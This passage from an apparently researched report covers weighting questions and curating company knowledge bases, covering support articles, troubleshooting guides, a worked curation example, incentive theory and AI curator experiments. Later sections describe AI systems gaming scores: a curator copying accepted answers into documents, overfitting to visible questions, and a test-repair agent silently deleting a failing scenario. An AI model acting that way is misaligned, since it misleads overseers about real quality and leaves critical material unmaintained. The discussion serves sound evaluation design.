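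Fines are useful for weighting questions about legal duties, since the law often states a maximum. But regulators seldom impose the maximum, so the company needs to multiply a realistic fine by the chance of receiving one. Fines also reflect what lawmakers chose to punish, so a wrong answer that injures someone without breaking a rule would have no weight.

Staff time is the easiest to measure and works well for the password question, but it leaves out customers' time unless the company adds it. Converting hours into money gives more weight to highly paid staff, so a lawyer's five minutes may count more than a cleaner's fifteen. Counting hours avoids this but treats all delays of the same length as equally harmful.

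**Revenue at risk** is the income that the company could lose after a wrong answer. Sales departments can easily overstate it. If ten questions concern the same €2 million contract and each one gets the full value, the total risk in the question set comes to €20 million. Each question's weight should instead be the chance that a wrong answer to it loses the contract, multiplied by the profit rather than the revenue. For a 1% chance and a profit of €300,000, that is €3,000.

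A company can add these figures together for one question if they describe separate losses, but they sometimes overlap. The cost of a production stoppage might already include the wages of the staff who had to wait, and a fine might be part of the recorded cost of an incident. None of the four figures fully counts harm to people outside the company, such as neighbours of the boiler house, unless a court or regulator makes the company pay for it. The company has to estimate that harm separately, as the medical benchmark did with its severity ratings, or put the question on the mandatory list.

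## Support and incident documents kept by usage

Support staff seldom know how much each document is worth in money, but their software counts how often people use it. Some desks use these counts to decide which documents to write, check and keep. The Consortium for Service Innovation, a non-profit association, developed one such method, Knowledge-Centered Service (KCS), over more than thirty years, mostly with customer support teams and internal help desks. Its latest guide, *Knowledge-Centered Success* (2027), changes the method's name but keeps the abbreviation.

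### From a customer's question to an article

The Consortium's *The Purpose Behind the Practices* sets out the daily routine, and its *Technique 5.3* adds the longer-term work. Together they amount to five steps:

1. A customer reports a problem, and the support worker searches the knowledge base early and often while working on it.
2. If an article helps, the worker records that use and corrects or flags anything wrong in the article.
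3. If no article exists, the worker writes one, using the customer's own description of the problem.
4. Experts in each subject study which articles people use most. They write fuller articles on common themes and ask product teams to remove the causes of frequent problems.
5. The experts also decide which articles to archive, looking at views, recorded uses, dates and whether the company still supports the product.

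Staff should write an article only once there is demand for it. Problems that testers encounter before a product's release count as demand.

The second step replaces scheduled checking. The Consortium's *Technique 2.1* calls this "reuse is review" and advises against spending time or money reviewing articles that nobody uses. This applies frequency weighting to a curator's time instead of a score. If every use is equally likely to lead to a correction, an article with 1,000 uses gets 1,000 times as much checking as an article with one.

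Unlike keeping an article, writing one needs only a single request to justify it. The Consortium's *Technique 4.1*, from the previous edition, estimates that staff will rarely or never reuse up to 80% of articles. It recommends writing them all anyway, since nobody can predict which ones will matter. But a question gets no article until someone asks it, so a company that followed this rule strictly would have no shutdown procedure when its first gas leak happened.

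The method makes some allowance for stakes. Experts can write articles on critical procedures, and the archiving checklist includes a question about whether valuable customers still use old products. The Consortium's *Technique 5.2* describes a setting that controls who may change sensitive, critical or regulated articles. The setting protects these articles from careless edits but does not require anyone to check whether they are still correct.

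Usage counts can mislead a curator who counts only staff use. *Technique 4.1* reports that customers of high-tech companies use a good self-service site about ten times as often as they contact support. An article that staff never open may therefore be popular with customers, and the curator could archive it by mistake.

### Reported results of KCS

The Consortium's *KCS Benefits* claims that the method improves resolution times by 25% to 50% within three to nine months. Its *KCS Case Studies* lists a 52% "faster time to relief" reported by the software company ServiceNow. These figures need independent confirmation because the Consortium promotes the method and ServiceNow sells knowledge management software.

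The Consortium's *Technique 8.3* gives an example in which a support worker's daily capacity rises from 12 incidents to 18.9. The increase is calculated from assumed inputs, such as 7 minutes to resolve a known problem and 40 minutes to resolve a new one.

Even a reliable average resolution time would mostly reflect common problems, so a support desk could halve it while its emergency procedures grew less accurate.

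### Troubleshooting guides at Microsoft

Engineers who keep online services running use similar documents called troubleshooting guides, each of which lists the steps for diagnosing and repairing one type of incident, such as a drop in a service's availability. Shetty, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *AutoTSG*, studied these guides at their employer, Microsoft, which had more than 50,000. Their data came from engineers' clicks on guide links during real incidents, so it shows which guides engineers opened, not just which ones a system recommended.

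Over four months, the data linked thousands of incidents to about 4,800 guides. About 53% of these guides had only one incident, and 8% had at least ten. Six had more than 100, with a maximum of 184. Most of the other 45,000 or so guides may have gone unused in that period, but the study does not specify whether its data covered the whole company.

The table shows how many guides engineers used at each level of severity, and the average time to bring an incident under control. A guide can appear in more than one row.

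| Severity | Guides used | Average time without a guide | Average time with a guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outage | 30 | 36 hours | 2 hours |
| High | 1,893 | 18 hours | 13 hours |
| Medium | 3,048 | not analysed | not analysed |
| Low | 840 | not analysed | not analysed |

The text of the study reverses the table's two times for outages, giving 36 hours for incidents with a guide, although it describes this as an improvement. The table is almost certainly right, because outages and high-severity incidents without a guide averaged 19 hours combined, and an average of 18 and 2 could not be that high.

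These differences do not prove that guides save this much time. Teams tend to write guides for problems they have seen before, which are probably easier to fix anyway. The 2-hour average for outages may also be based on very few incidents.

Suppose, though, that the guides account for all the time saved. The most used guide would have saved 5 hours on each of 184 incidents, or 920 hours, if all the incidents were high-severity. A guide used in a single outage would have saved 34 hours. If an hour of outage costs more than 27 times as much as an hour of a high-severity incident, the guide used once would have prevented the greater loss. A curator who ranked guides by use would put that guide in the bottom half of the list.

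### Faults that users find and faults that wait

Shetty and colleagues also analysed 428 comments that engineers left on 394 guides. The most common subject was missing information (32%), followed by broken links (13%) and incorrect content (11%). Empty guides and outdated guides each accounted for 7%. About 86% of the comments came with a thumbs-down, but this is not the share of guides with faults, because people are more likely to comment when something is wrong. The comments also exclude any faults in guides that nobody opened.

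A short calculation shows what this means for rare guides. Let d be the chance that someone who uses a faulty document gets it corrected, f the number of uses per year and c the cost of each use while the fault remains. On average:

Uses before the correction = 1/d

Time before the correction = 1/(f × d) years

Loss from the fault = c/d

For the password article, f is 20,000 and c is €10. If one user in 20 gets the fault corrected, it lasts about nine hours and costs the company about €200. For the gas procedure, f is 1 and c is €1 million. Everyone would notice a failed shutdown, so d is 1, but the fault lasts a year on average and costs €1 million.

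The formula for the loss does not include frequency. If leaks came once in ten years instead of every year, the loss would come later but would be just as large, unless someone happened to rewrite the procedure first. Review through reuse therefore works well only if the company can withstand the first few errors.

Even in popular documents, d can be low. One engineer told Shetty and colleagues about helping coworkers with guides every day because the guides were "bad and confusing". People who know a system well can work around a missing step without editing the guide.

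### AI agents that follow or write guides

In *StepFly*, Mao, Li and colleagues (2025) examined 92 Microsoft guides, chosen partly because engineers had recently used them in many incidents. Unclear or imprecise instructions made up 37% of the faults they found, and problems with database queries, such as a fixed date that the reader has to replace, made up 27%. They concluded that most of the guides were not ready for an AI agent to follow. Frequent use had not removed these faults, probably because human readers could cope with them.

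Their own agent, using OpenAI's GPT-4.1, followed guides successfully in about 94% of runs. But the test covered 80 real incidents and 15 widely used guides, which experienced engineers had first revised thoroughly. It did not measure how an agent would do with a guide that nobody had opened for three years.

AI agents also change what an article's use count means. According to the Consortium's *What's New in Knowledge-Centered Success?*, the new KCS guide covers answers from AI tools as well as from people, and the method now lets authorised systems update articles. If an agent follows a wrong step without noticing, the use count goes up even though nobody has reviewed the article. A use counts as a review only if the agent checks whether the step worked and reports any failure.

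*FixItFlow* (Unnikrishnan, Goel and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to turn records of resolved incidents into guides. To prevent invented instructions, every command in a guide had to match, character for character, something an engineer had written during an incident. A match shows that an engineer once wrote the command, but not that it still works.

In a survey of 26 engineers, 61.5% gave the guides a positive rating for clarity, 42.3% for accuracy and 23.1% for completeness. Only 19.2% were satisfied overall. The paper's summary also mentions a 2.3-fold reduction in repair time, but this figure compares incidents with and without a linked guide. It is not a test of the generated guides, and it has the same weakness as the earlier comparison of repair times.

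The system also learns only from past incidents with at least six comments by engineers, so it can't write a guide for a failure the company has never had.

### Review dates, named owners and drills

A company can check a rare document without waiting for someone to need it. Suppose a check always finds a fault, checks take place at intervals of T years, and a fault appears at a random moment between two checks. If emergencies happen at random f times a year, the chance that one comes before the next check is

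1 − (1 − e^(−f × T)) / (f × T)

The table applies this to the gas procedure, with one leak a year on average.

| Time between checks | Chance that a leak comes first | Expected loss per fault |
|---|---|---|
| No checks | 100% | €1,000,000 |
| Two years | 57% | €568,000 |
| One year | 37% | €368,000 |
| Three months | 12% | €115,000 |
| One month | 4% | €41,000 |

Moving from yearly to quarterly checks saves about €253,000 per fault. If each check costs €2,000, the three extra checks cost €6,000 a year, so they are worthwhile if the procedure develops a fault more often than about once in 42 years. Even monthly checks would add almost nothing for the password article, because users would normally get a fault corrected within a day.

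**Review dates** are the simplest way to schedule such checks. Under Miami University's *Best Practice*, an article automatically goes to the archive 30 days after its review date. This clears out articles that nobody maintains, but it is dangerous for an emergency procedure, because one missed review would remove a document that may still be correct. It would be safer to send the reminder to a manager and leave the procedure in place with a warning.

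A named owner makes it clear who has to do the review. However, *Technique 5.3* calls individual ownership "death to successful knowledge management practices", because staff who think an article belongs to a colleague may write a duplicate instead of correcting it. The University of Maryland doesn't assign owners to ordinary KCS articles. It asks for an ownership group for other articles and has a separate category for articles with legal consequences. A company could similarly assign a group to each high-stakes document and leave the rest to whoever uses them.

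Drills can reveal errors that a reader might miss. A reviewer at a desk may approve a gas procedure that refers to a valve key in a cabinet, while a person who walks through the steps will discover that the key has moved. A drill adds a use of the procedure in which a mistake does very little harm. The simulator scenarios let reactor operators practise their skills in this way, and can also expose a bad procedure.

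Software can do part of the checking. Mao and colleagues built a tool that detected 78% of the faults their annotators had marked in guides, and 85% of its warnings were correct. It works equally well on unused guides, but it checks only the text, so it can't detect commands that no longer run. Shetty and colleagues proposed turning guides into programs that engineers could test like other software. On the 15 most used guides, their tool could correctly convert an average of 21% of the lines. Most of the other lines were headings, explanations and similar text that can't be executed.

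Shetty and colleagues recommended maintaining and testing guides and having users review them, based on experience at Microsoft. They did not measure whether guides handled this way had fewer faults or led to faster repairs. The case for checking rare guides on a schedule therefore rests mainly on the arithmetic above, which depends on how many faults a check finds.

### Whether unused articles cost little to keep

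Defenders of usage-based curation can reply that it does not require deleting rare documents. *Technique 5.3* argues that the age and size of a knowledge base should not matter, because a good search shows only relevant articles. It also suggests that a rarely used article may be worth more than a popular one when someone needs it, since staff already know the answers in popular articles.

This point is sound because an article's value depends on how much worse people would do without it, and many employees could reset a password by asking a colleague. The point applies less to an AI assistant that relies on documents even for common answers.

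The claim about search is weaker. *HoH* (2025), a benchmark on outdated information in retrieval-augmented generation, found that search methods returned outdated documents more than half the time. Methods that ignored dates returned them slightly more often than current ones. These rates apply only to questions for which an outdated document exists, so they don't show how common the problem is in a typical company. But an old version of a procedure uses nearly the same words as the new one, so a search that compares words or meanings has little basis for ranking the new version higher.

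In the same benchmark, outdated documents harmed answers far more than passages that were only distracting. Adding six distracting passages changed the accuracy of Llama-70B, a large model, by less than 1%. Keeping an unused article about another subject therefore does little harm, as the Consortium argues, but keeping one that contradicts a current article can make answers much worse.

Two KCS rules together make this worse. Staff keep unused articles and don't review them, so outdated articles can accumulate unnoticed. The method tells staff to merge duplicates only when both appear in the same search. By then, an assistant may already have used the wrong one.

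Archiving takes an outdated article out of use without deleting it. At Chico State, the public can't see archived articles, but reviewers can still find them. Purdue University's *Knowledge Base Article Management* recommends archiving a little-used article instead of deleting it if it may still matter to a small audience. This preserves the text, but an employee who smells gas at night and can't see the archive still can't read it. It therefore makes sense to archive an emergency procedure when a newer version replaces it, but not because it is rarely used.

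A company can test how much harm its old articles do by adding faulty copies of documents to a test store and checking whether the assistant repeats the faults. *RAGStress* (2026) uses this design with 14,042 exam questions. Each question has one clean document and 12 corrupted ones, which cover four types of fault at three levels of severity. "Severity" means how badly a document is damaged, not how much harm a wrong answer would do, so the company would still have to choose its own high-stakes documents for the test.

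The easiest time to deal with an outdated article is when someone writes its replacement. That person knows what has changed and can search for older versions straight away, including ones with no recorded use.

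## One document store curated under different weightings

The cases so far differ in their questions, systems and costs, so they can't isolate the effect of changing the weighting. The invented example below changes only the weighting. A company's knowledge base has six documents, each answering one question, and its curator has 10 hours a month to maintain them. Maintained documents give right answers, and neglected ones give wrong answers. The figures for passwords and gas leaks differ from the earlier ones.

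| Document | Questions a month | Stakes | Hours a month | Monthly loss if neglected | Loss per hour of upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Password reset | 5,000 | €4 | 6 | €20,000 | €3,333 |
| Expense limits | 800 | €25 | 3 | €20,000 | €6,667 |
| Parental leave | 150 | €200 | 3 | €30,000 | €10,000 |
| Contract renewal | 60 | €1,500 | 4 | €90,000 | €22,500 |
| Breach notification | 0.5 | €100,000 | 2 | €50,000 | €25,000 |
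| Gas-leak shutdown | 0.01 | €3 million | 6 | €30,000 | €5,000 |
| **Total** | | | 24 | €240,000 | |

The breach document explains whom to notify, and how quickly, after a loss of personal data. A rate of 0.01 gas leaks a month is about one every eight years.

### What each weighting leads the curator to keep

Looking after all six documents would take 24 hours, but the curator has only 10, so they have to choose. Mathematicians call this a knapsack problem, after a hiker packing the most valuable items that fit in a bag. The curator adds up the scoring weights of the documents in each bundle that fits into 10 hours, then keeps the bundle with the highest total. Only 12 bundles need to be compared, because every other bundle that fits leaves enough time for another document.

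| Weighting | Documents kept | Hours used | Monthly loss avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Passwords, expenses | 9 | €40,000 |
| Logarithmic | Expenses, leave, contracts | 10 | €140,000 |
| Stakes | Breach, gas leak | 8 | €80,000 |
| Frequency times stakes | Leave, contracts, breach | 9 | €170,000 |
| Equal | Four bundles tie | 8 to 10 | €100,000 to €170,000 |

Weighting by frequency times stakes necessarily gives the best result, because its weights are the losses themselves. Weighting by frequency alone gives the worst. A store with good documents on passwords and expenses scores 96.5% on a frequency-weighted test but avoids only a sixth of the loss. The store that avoids the most loss scores 3.5% on the same test, so a manager who saw only that score would probably replace the curator.

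Weighting by stakes alone leads the curator to spend six hours on a document that people need once in eight years, while wrong answers about contracts cost €90,000 a month. With equal weights, all sets of three documents that fit rank the same. The four possible sets avoid €100,000, €140,000, €160,000 and €170,000 in costs. A curator who chose among them at random would avoid €142,500 on average, slightly more than with logarithmic weighting.

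### What the logarithm changes

Logarithms preserve order, so the most frequent question still has the most weight. The natural logarithm of 1+f gives weights of 8.5 for passwords, 6.7 for expenses, 5.0 for leave, 4.1 for contracts, 0.4 for breaches and 0.01 for gas leaks. If every document took the same number of hours, the curator would keep the same documents under frequency weighting and logarithmic weighting.

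Weighting by frequency and weighting by logarithm lead to different choices only when one document competes for time with several others. Both curators in the example keep the expenses document, then choose between the passwords document and the pair on leave and contracts. Passwords score higher by frequency (5,000 to 210), but the pair scores higher by logarithm (9.1 to 8.5). Adding the logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the counts after adding one to each, and 151 × 61 = 9,211, which is more than 5,001.

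This result depends on the period over which the curator counts questions. With weekly instead of monthly counts, passwords have about 1,154 questions, leave 35 and contracts 14. Leave and contracts together now score lower than passwords, because 36 × 15 is only about 530, so the curator keeps passwords and expenses. Depending on the counting period, the selection made from the same query log avoids either €140,000 or €40,000 a month. A longer period multiplies every count by the same factor, which adds nearly the same amount to the logarithm of each frequent question, so bundles with more documents gain more. The period doesn't affect selections made by frequency or by frequency times stakes, because the shared factor cancels out.

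The good result with monthly counts is also partly luck. If a wrong answer about contracts cost €15 instead of €1,500, the curator would still keep expenses, leave and contracts, but would avoid only €50,900 in losses. The best bundle would then be expenses, leave and breach notification, which would avoid €100,000.

### The cost of a floor

Suppose the company puts the gas-leak question on a mandatory list, as the nuclear regulator does with critical tasks. The curator then has to spend six hours on the gas-leak document, and the best use of the remaining four is contract renewal. Curating these two documents avoids €120,000 of errors a month, which is €50,000 less than the curator could avoid without the requirement. Over the 100 months that pass between leaks on average, the company would suffer €8 million in errors about leave and breaches to prevent one €3 million error about a leak.

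If the company added a second floor by making breach notification mandatory too, the curator would avoid only €80,000, the same as with stakes alone. The two mandatory documents would take eight hours, and no other document would fit into the remaining two.

These costs exist only because the curator's time is fixed. With 15 hours, the curator could keep the gas-leak document as well as leave, contracts and breach notification, and avoid €200,000 a month. Hiring someone for the five extra hours would be worthwhile at any rate up to €6,000 an hour. Before accepting the cost of a floor, a company should check whether a few more hours would make the choice unnecessary.

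The company could also maintain the gas-leak document less often. Six hours of work twice a year averages one hour a month, which is the hour the best bundle leaves unused. The procedure might be out of date for part of the year, but if the boiler house seldom changes, this would prevent most of the expected loss from gas leaks without giving up any other document. The example leaves out this option because it assumes that a document is either fully kept up or useless.

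### Errors in the estimate for a rare event

Without a floor, the gas-leak document would get its six hours only if it were worth more than the leave and breach-notification documents combined, which means over €80,000 a month instead of the estimated €30,000. It would be worth that much if either its frequency or its stakes were more than 2.7 times the estimate, for example if there were one leak every three years or if each error cost just over €8 million.

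An error of that size is easy to make because no single year's log can give an estimate close to 0.01 leaks a month. If leaks happen at random, the chance of seeing none in a year is e^(−0.12), or 89%, and the log would then give the document no weight. If one leak did happen, the estimate would be 0.083 leaks a month, and the document would seem to be worth €250,000 a month, more than eight times its true value.

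Months without a leak lower the upper bound on the leak rate only slowly. After 12 such months, the 95% upper bound is about 3/12, or 0.25 a month, which is 25 times the estimate. The site would need more than nine years without a leak to bring the bound below 0.027, the rate at which the gas-leak document would belong in the best bundle. Records from similar sites are far more informative. Fifty boiler houses observed for ten years would have about 60 leaks at the estimated rate, enough to estimate their average rate to within about 25%, though the company's own site may be safer or more dangerous than average.

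Uncertainty about the leak rate can raise the weight. Suppose an engineer thinks that 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 leaks a month are equally likely rates. The middle value is 0.01, but expected loss depends on the average, which is 0.037. At that rate, the curator should keep the gas-leak document. Wrongly neglecting the document is also more expensive than wrongly keeping it. Neglecting it costs €220,000 a month if the true rate is 0.1, while keeping it costs €50,000 a month if the true rate is 0.01.

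Like the gas-leak estimate, the €25 estimate for the cost of an expense error could change the choice. If the real cost were more than 1.5 times that, the expenses document would replace parental leave. But the log has 800 expense questions a month, so their frequency is easy to count, and a finance clerk could check the €25 against a sample of real errors.

### Losses the company could not survive

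Expected loss treats a 1% chance of losing €3 million as equivalent to losing €30,000 for certain. This may suit a company with billions in reserves. But a single such error could bankrupt a company with €2 million, which would then gain nothing from having avoided thousands of small errors about leave.

Economists often represent this aversion with a risk tolerance R. It is roughly the amount for which the company would just accept an even bet to win R or lose half of R. If errors happen at random, the weight that takes this aversion into account is

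w = f × R × (e^(c/R) − 1)

When R is much larger than the stakes c, this is almost the same as f × c. When c is larger than R, the weight rises steeply. The table shows the effect on the gas-leak document. The other documents' weights change by about 5% at most.

| Risk tolerance | Weight of the gas-leak document | Best bundle |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | €30,000 | Leave, contracts, breach |
| €10 million | €35,000 | Leave, contracts, breach |
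| €3 million | €52,000 | Leave, contracts, breach |
| €1 million | €191,000 | Contracts, gas leak |

The choice changes at a risk tolerance (R) of about €1.7 million. Below this, the company would look after the gas-leak document even without a floor. A floor leads to the same choice without anyone having to estimate R, which managers may find hard to agree on.

For a large company, this argument is weaker, and the case for a floor depends more on people who might be injured or killed. Insurance can repay the company's €3 million but can't undo an injury. If the company believes that no saving on expenses or leave can make up for such harm, it should use a floor, which costs €50,000 a month. The argument doesn't justify a floor for every high-stakes question. A company that could easily absorb a €100,000 fine has no reason to treat breach notification this way. Even a good document doesn't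 remove the danger, since an employee may not read it in time, so an automatic shut-off valve might be a better use of that money.

### Weights as incentives

The example assumes that the curator only carries out a calculation. In practice, a company scores the curator's work, and the curator adapts to the score. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) studied this problem for employees with several tasks in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*. Paying for results motivates employees to work harder, but it also directs their attention towards the tasks that affect their pay.

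Their main example is paying teachers according to pupils' test scores. Teachers may spend more time on the basic skills in the tests and less on curiosity or creative thinking. They may also cheat. In 1989, a geography teacher in South Carolina was caught giving pupils the answers to a statewide test to improve her own rating. An AI curator that copies accepted answers from a question set into the documents would be cheating in much the same way.

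In one version of the model, employees can move their time freely between tasks, so they spend it wherever an extra hour earns them the most. If the employer can't measure one task, extra time on it earns them nothing, and any reward for a measured task draws all their time away from the unmeasured one. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that when the unmeasured task is essential, the employer does best to pay a fixed wage, even if the other tasks can be measured well.

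When the tasks compete less directly, a smaller reward can still make sense. Let B₁ be the value of an extra hour on the measured task and B₂ the value of an extra hour on the unmeasured one. Let d be the time the unmeasured task loses for each hour the measured task gains. If the measurement is exact and the employee still does some of both, their formula reduces to

reward per hour = B₁ − d × B₂

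In the example, an hour on passwords is worth €3,333 and an hour on the gas-leak document €5,000. If the test has no question about gas leaks, and each extra hour on passwords takes half an hour from the gas-leak document, the reward for password work should be 3,333 − 0.5 × 5,000 = €833 an hour, a quarter of its full value. If each extra hour takes more than two thirds of an hour from the gas-leak document, the company shouldn't reward password work at all.

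An AI curator earns no wage, but a company gives it a similar incentive by training it on a score or keeping only the edits that raise the score. A question with no weight is then an unmeasured task. The comparison is imperfect, since the model assumes that employees willingly do some work without extra pay. A language model may also follow an instruction to look after documents outside the test, but less reliably if training rewards it for ignoring the instruction.

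One remedy Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest that doesn't require better measurement is for an employer to restrict what employees do instead of rewarding them, for example by banning outside work during office hours. The equivalent for a document store is to limit who may change critical articles, as in Knowledge-Centered Service.

The other remedy is to give easily measured tasks to one person and poorly measured tasks to another. An AI agent could maintain the password and expenses documents and be scored on them, while a safety engineer maintained the emergency documents without a score. In the model, only one person should also be responsible for each task. The Consortium for Service Innovation's objection to individual owners matters less for emergency procedures, because they have hardly any readers who could correct them.

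### Experiments with AI curators

*Training a Knowledge Base* (Pan and Yu, 2026) shows how closely an AI curator's work follows the questions it receives. Pan and Yu built a store of 5,864 one-sentence documents about 500 fictional people. For each training question, a language model gave an answer, saw the correct one and then edited the store. Its most useful edits created index documents, such as a page linking to everyone who lives in a certain city. After the model had gone through 100 questions twice, a separate copy of it answered test questions using the finished store.

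Each question had two "keys", the people, places, jobs or relations it named. The test had four groups of 34 questions, which differed in how many of their keys had appeared in training. F1 measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how well the words of an answer match those of the accepted answer.

| Test questions | F1 before curation | F1 after curation |
|---|---|---|
| Same questions as in training | 0.618 | 0.912 |
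| New questions, both keys in training | 0.765 | 0.941 |
| New questions, one key in training | 0.647 | 0.706 |
| New questions, neither key in training | 0.794 | 0.765 |

The curator improved only what the training questions covered. The small fall in the last row is about one question in 34, so it may be chance, but Pan and Yu also report a fall for such questions on another benchmark. They attribute it to the new index pages, which displace other documents from the search results. Curation can therefore make a neglected document harder to find without changing it.

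These results come from one run with short, artificial documents, but they suggest what would happen in the invented store. If training questions came from real traffic, only about one in 600,000 would concern a gas leak. Pan and Yu present learning from live traffic as an advantage because the curator would concentrate on what people ask, though they didn't test this. Learning from live traffic would weight questions by frequency, even if nobody had decided to do so.

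They also tested an index that covered every person and topic in the store without using any questions. It reached an F1 of 0.919 across all 136 test questions, compared with 0.831 for the trained curator and 0.706 for the original store. It needed about 100 times as many links. This kind of curation looks safer for rare questions because it doesn't depend on anyone having asked them.

A score can also rise because the curator adds documents that help only with the training questions. In an earlier version of the experiment, 80% of the documents the curator wrote just stated the answer to a training question. After Pan and Yu changed the instructions to say that an index should point to other documents, not list answers, 84% of new documents were real indexes. In another early run, the curator made the store five times as large and lowered F1 by 17 points, although each edit looked reasonable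 by itself.

*WRITEBACK-RAG* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to condense useful passages into short new documents, guided by training questions with known answers. Accuracy on separate test questions rose in all 48 combinations of search method, benchmark and model tested, by 2.14 points on average. However, the method writes a new document only when the search step has already improved the answer to a training question. If the store lacks the gas procedure, a question about it produces no new document, however much weight the question has.

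It also only adds documents, so outdated pages remain. *STACKFEED* (2024) had already argued for editing documents directly, because a new document may contradict an old one that is still in the store. In that system, each agent edits one document using experts' feedback, and all the agents share one overall reward.

A curator can also receive a penalty for doing damage elsewhere. Ming, Li and Que (2026), in *WikiLoop*, trained a model to edit a wiki about the works of five Chinese writers. The wiki's format came from an earlier project, *Retrieval as Reasoning* (2026), which also kept an "Error Book" to reduce recurring mistakes. For each proposed edit, a fixed search agent answered several questions before and after the change. Up to three of them concerned material the edit should improve. Two others, the guard questions, concerned unrelated pages. In simplified form,

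reward = gain on target questions − λ × loss on guard questions − penalties for long or untidy edits

where λ sets how much damage to the guard questions matters. With the guard questions, the average damage to unrelated answers fell from 0.046 to 0.016, on a scale with a maximum near 1. The improvement on target questions fell only from 12.8 to 12.1 points. This is encouraging, because it means that protecting other questions need not cost much.

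The guard questions don't fully guarantee a minimum standard. A gain on one could offset a loss on the other in the model's reward, so a mandatory question would need its own check after every edit. Ming and colleagues also discarded each edit after testing it, so the experiment didn't test what happens when thousands of edits accumulate. A guard question also protects only an answer that is already right. In the invented store, a neglected gas procedure gives a wrong answer before and after every edit, so the curator would never receive a penalty for it.

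*AskALCF* (Jiang, Keceli and colleagues, 2026), the most realistic of these projects, still leaves decisions to people. It analysed 2,174 support exchanges at Argonne National Laboratory's supercomputing centre in the United States. When a search found too little, the system checked whether the answer existed anywhere in the documents, which separates missing documents from search failures. The share of failures it could not assign to a cause fell from 41.4% to 14.2%.

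For complex questions, the system decides which parts of an answer are essential before checking whether the documents cover them, so it can't label a gap unimportant after finding it. A company could likewise set its scoring weights before anyone sees the results. Jiang and colleagues require human approval for every change to the documents, and no change had yet reached the live system. Their evidence is therefore about finding gaps, and only gaps that someone's question had revealed.

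### When poor answers shrink the log

Curation also changes the question frequencies that the weights depend on. Employees who keep getting wrong answers about contracts may stop asking the assistant and instead guess or ask a colleague. The log then contains fewer contract questions, which lowers their weight and makes it less likely that anyone will repair the document.

Suppose the company has been weighting questions by frequency, so the curator has neglected leave and contracts, and the number of questions about each topic drops by 30% a month. The company then switches to weighting by frequency times stakes, using the latest month's log. Experts supply the rates for breaches and gas leaks, so those rates don't shrink.

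| Months of neglect before the switch | Leave questions in the log | Contract questions in the log | Bundle chosen | Loss avoided if needs are unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 | 60 | Leave, contracts, breach | €170,000 |
| 2 | 74 | 29 | Expenses, contracts, breach | €160,000 |
| 7 | 12 | 5 | Breach, gas leak | €80,000 |

After seven months, even the best formula gives a poor result because its frequencies are wrong. The last column is calculated as if employees who stop asking still make the same mistakes. If they get the right answer from a colleague, the true loss is smaller, but it still includes the colleague's time, which isn't recorded in the log.

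The 30% drop is invented, and research on this effect is mostly theoretical. In the model of *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* (2019), people who experience low accuracy are more likely to leave a service. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (2018) examines how such departures reduce a group's share of later data. It shows that, under certain conditions, limiting the loss of the worst-served group keeps that group's share from falling below a minimum.

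Both works model groups of users leaving a service altogether. But an employee who gives up on contract questions may keep asking about passwords, so the assistant's total use could look normal while questions on one topic disappear. Poor answers can also temporarily increase the number of questions on a topic, as people rephrase the same question three or four times. Counting each person's need once, instead of every message, would correct for this.

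To detect shrinking topics, the company can compare the log with sources that don't depend on the assistant's quality, such as calls to the legal department or the number of contracts due for renewal. If 60 contracts come up for renewal every month but only five people ask about them, the people handling the rest either know the answer or have stopped asking. The company can also fix a neglected document, maintain it for a month or two, tell staff about it and see whether the questions return. A minimum standard for each department's documents would keep more topics in the log.

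### Held-out questions and changing samples

An AI curator that sees the same questions in every round can learn to do well on them without improving the store. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (2026) shows this with a question-answering system that repeatedly changed its memory and its choice of evidence. The system used the same 20 examples both to propose changes and to decide whether to accept them. Its score on those examples rose by as much as 24.44 points on average. On 100 separate questions, the gain peaked at 5.06 points after the first round, and by the tenth round the score was 2.15 points lower than at the start.

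A company that looked only at the 20 examples would have let the system continue, so it needs held-out questions that the curator never sees and that play no part in accepting edits. The curator can still know the topics and their weights. If the score rises on visible questions but not on held-out ones, the curator is probably overfitting to the visible questions.

The held-out questions should include some about documents that no visible question covers. Pan and Yu would have missed the lack of improvement on unfamiliar topics if all their test questions had shared keys with the training set. In the invented store, a reworded password question would test whether the password document is clear, but it would not test anything about breach notification.

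The company also has to keep the questions and their answers out of the curator's reach. *Practical Limits of Autonomous Test Repair* (2026) describes an AI agent that was supposed to repair software tests. After repeated failures, it silently deleted one scenario, and the remaining tests passed. A curator with permission to edit the question set could remove the gas-leak question in the same way. Answers can also enter a store by accident. *Delivered, Not Used* (2026) found that a collection of software repair notes contained material from earlier attempts at the benchmark's own problems, so some of its apparent usefulness came from advice about those problems.

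Drawing new questions for each test helps, as in the reactor exams, but a fixed bank eventually runs out. If the company draws 200 questions from a bank of 1,000 each month and shows the curator the results, the curator will have seen about 89% of the bank after ten months, so new questions have to replace old ones. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026), which is about prompts, not documents, recommends measuring held-out gains on a schedule, with fresh questions about different subjects. The company can choose its sampling rates freely if it reweights the results, as software testers do.

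Scores also depend on the grader. *Streaming Knowledge Compilation* (2026) tested a wiki that prioritises important news, with a language model grading answers from 1 to 5. On questions about recent events, answers written without any wiki scored highest, at 3.97, and answers from a wiki built with advance knowledge of which articles mattered scored lowest, at 3.45. The paper attributes this to the grader, which could not judge facts from after its training. An AI curator rewarded for such a score would learn to delete recent documents. For company questions, the grader needs an accepted answer from someone who knows the subject.

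Held-out questions help little with the gas-leak document because so few independent questions can be asked about it. An engineer still needs to check the document directly, and the curator can't pass that check by learning how the questions are worded.
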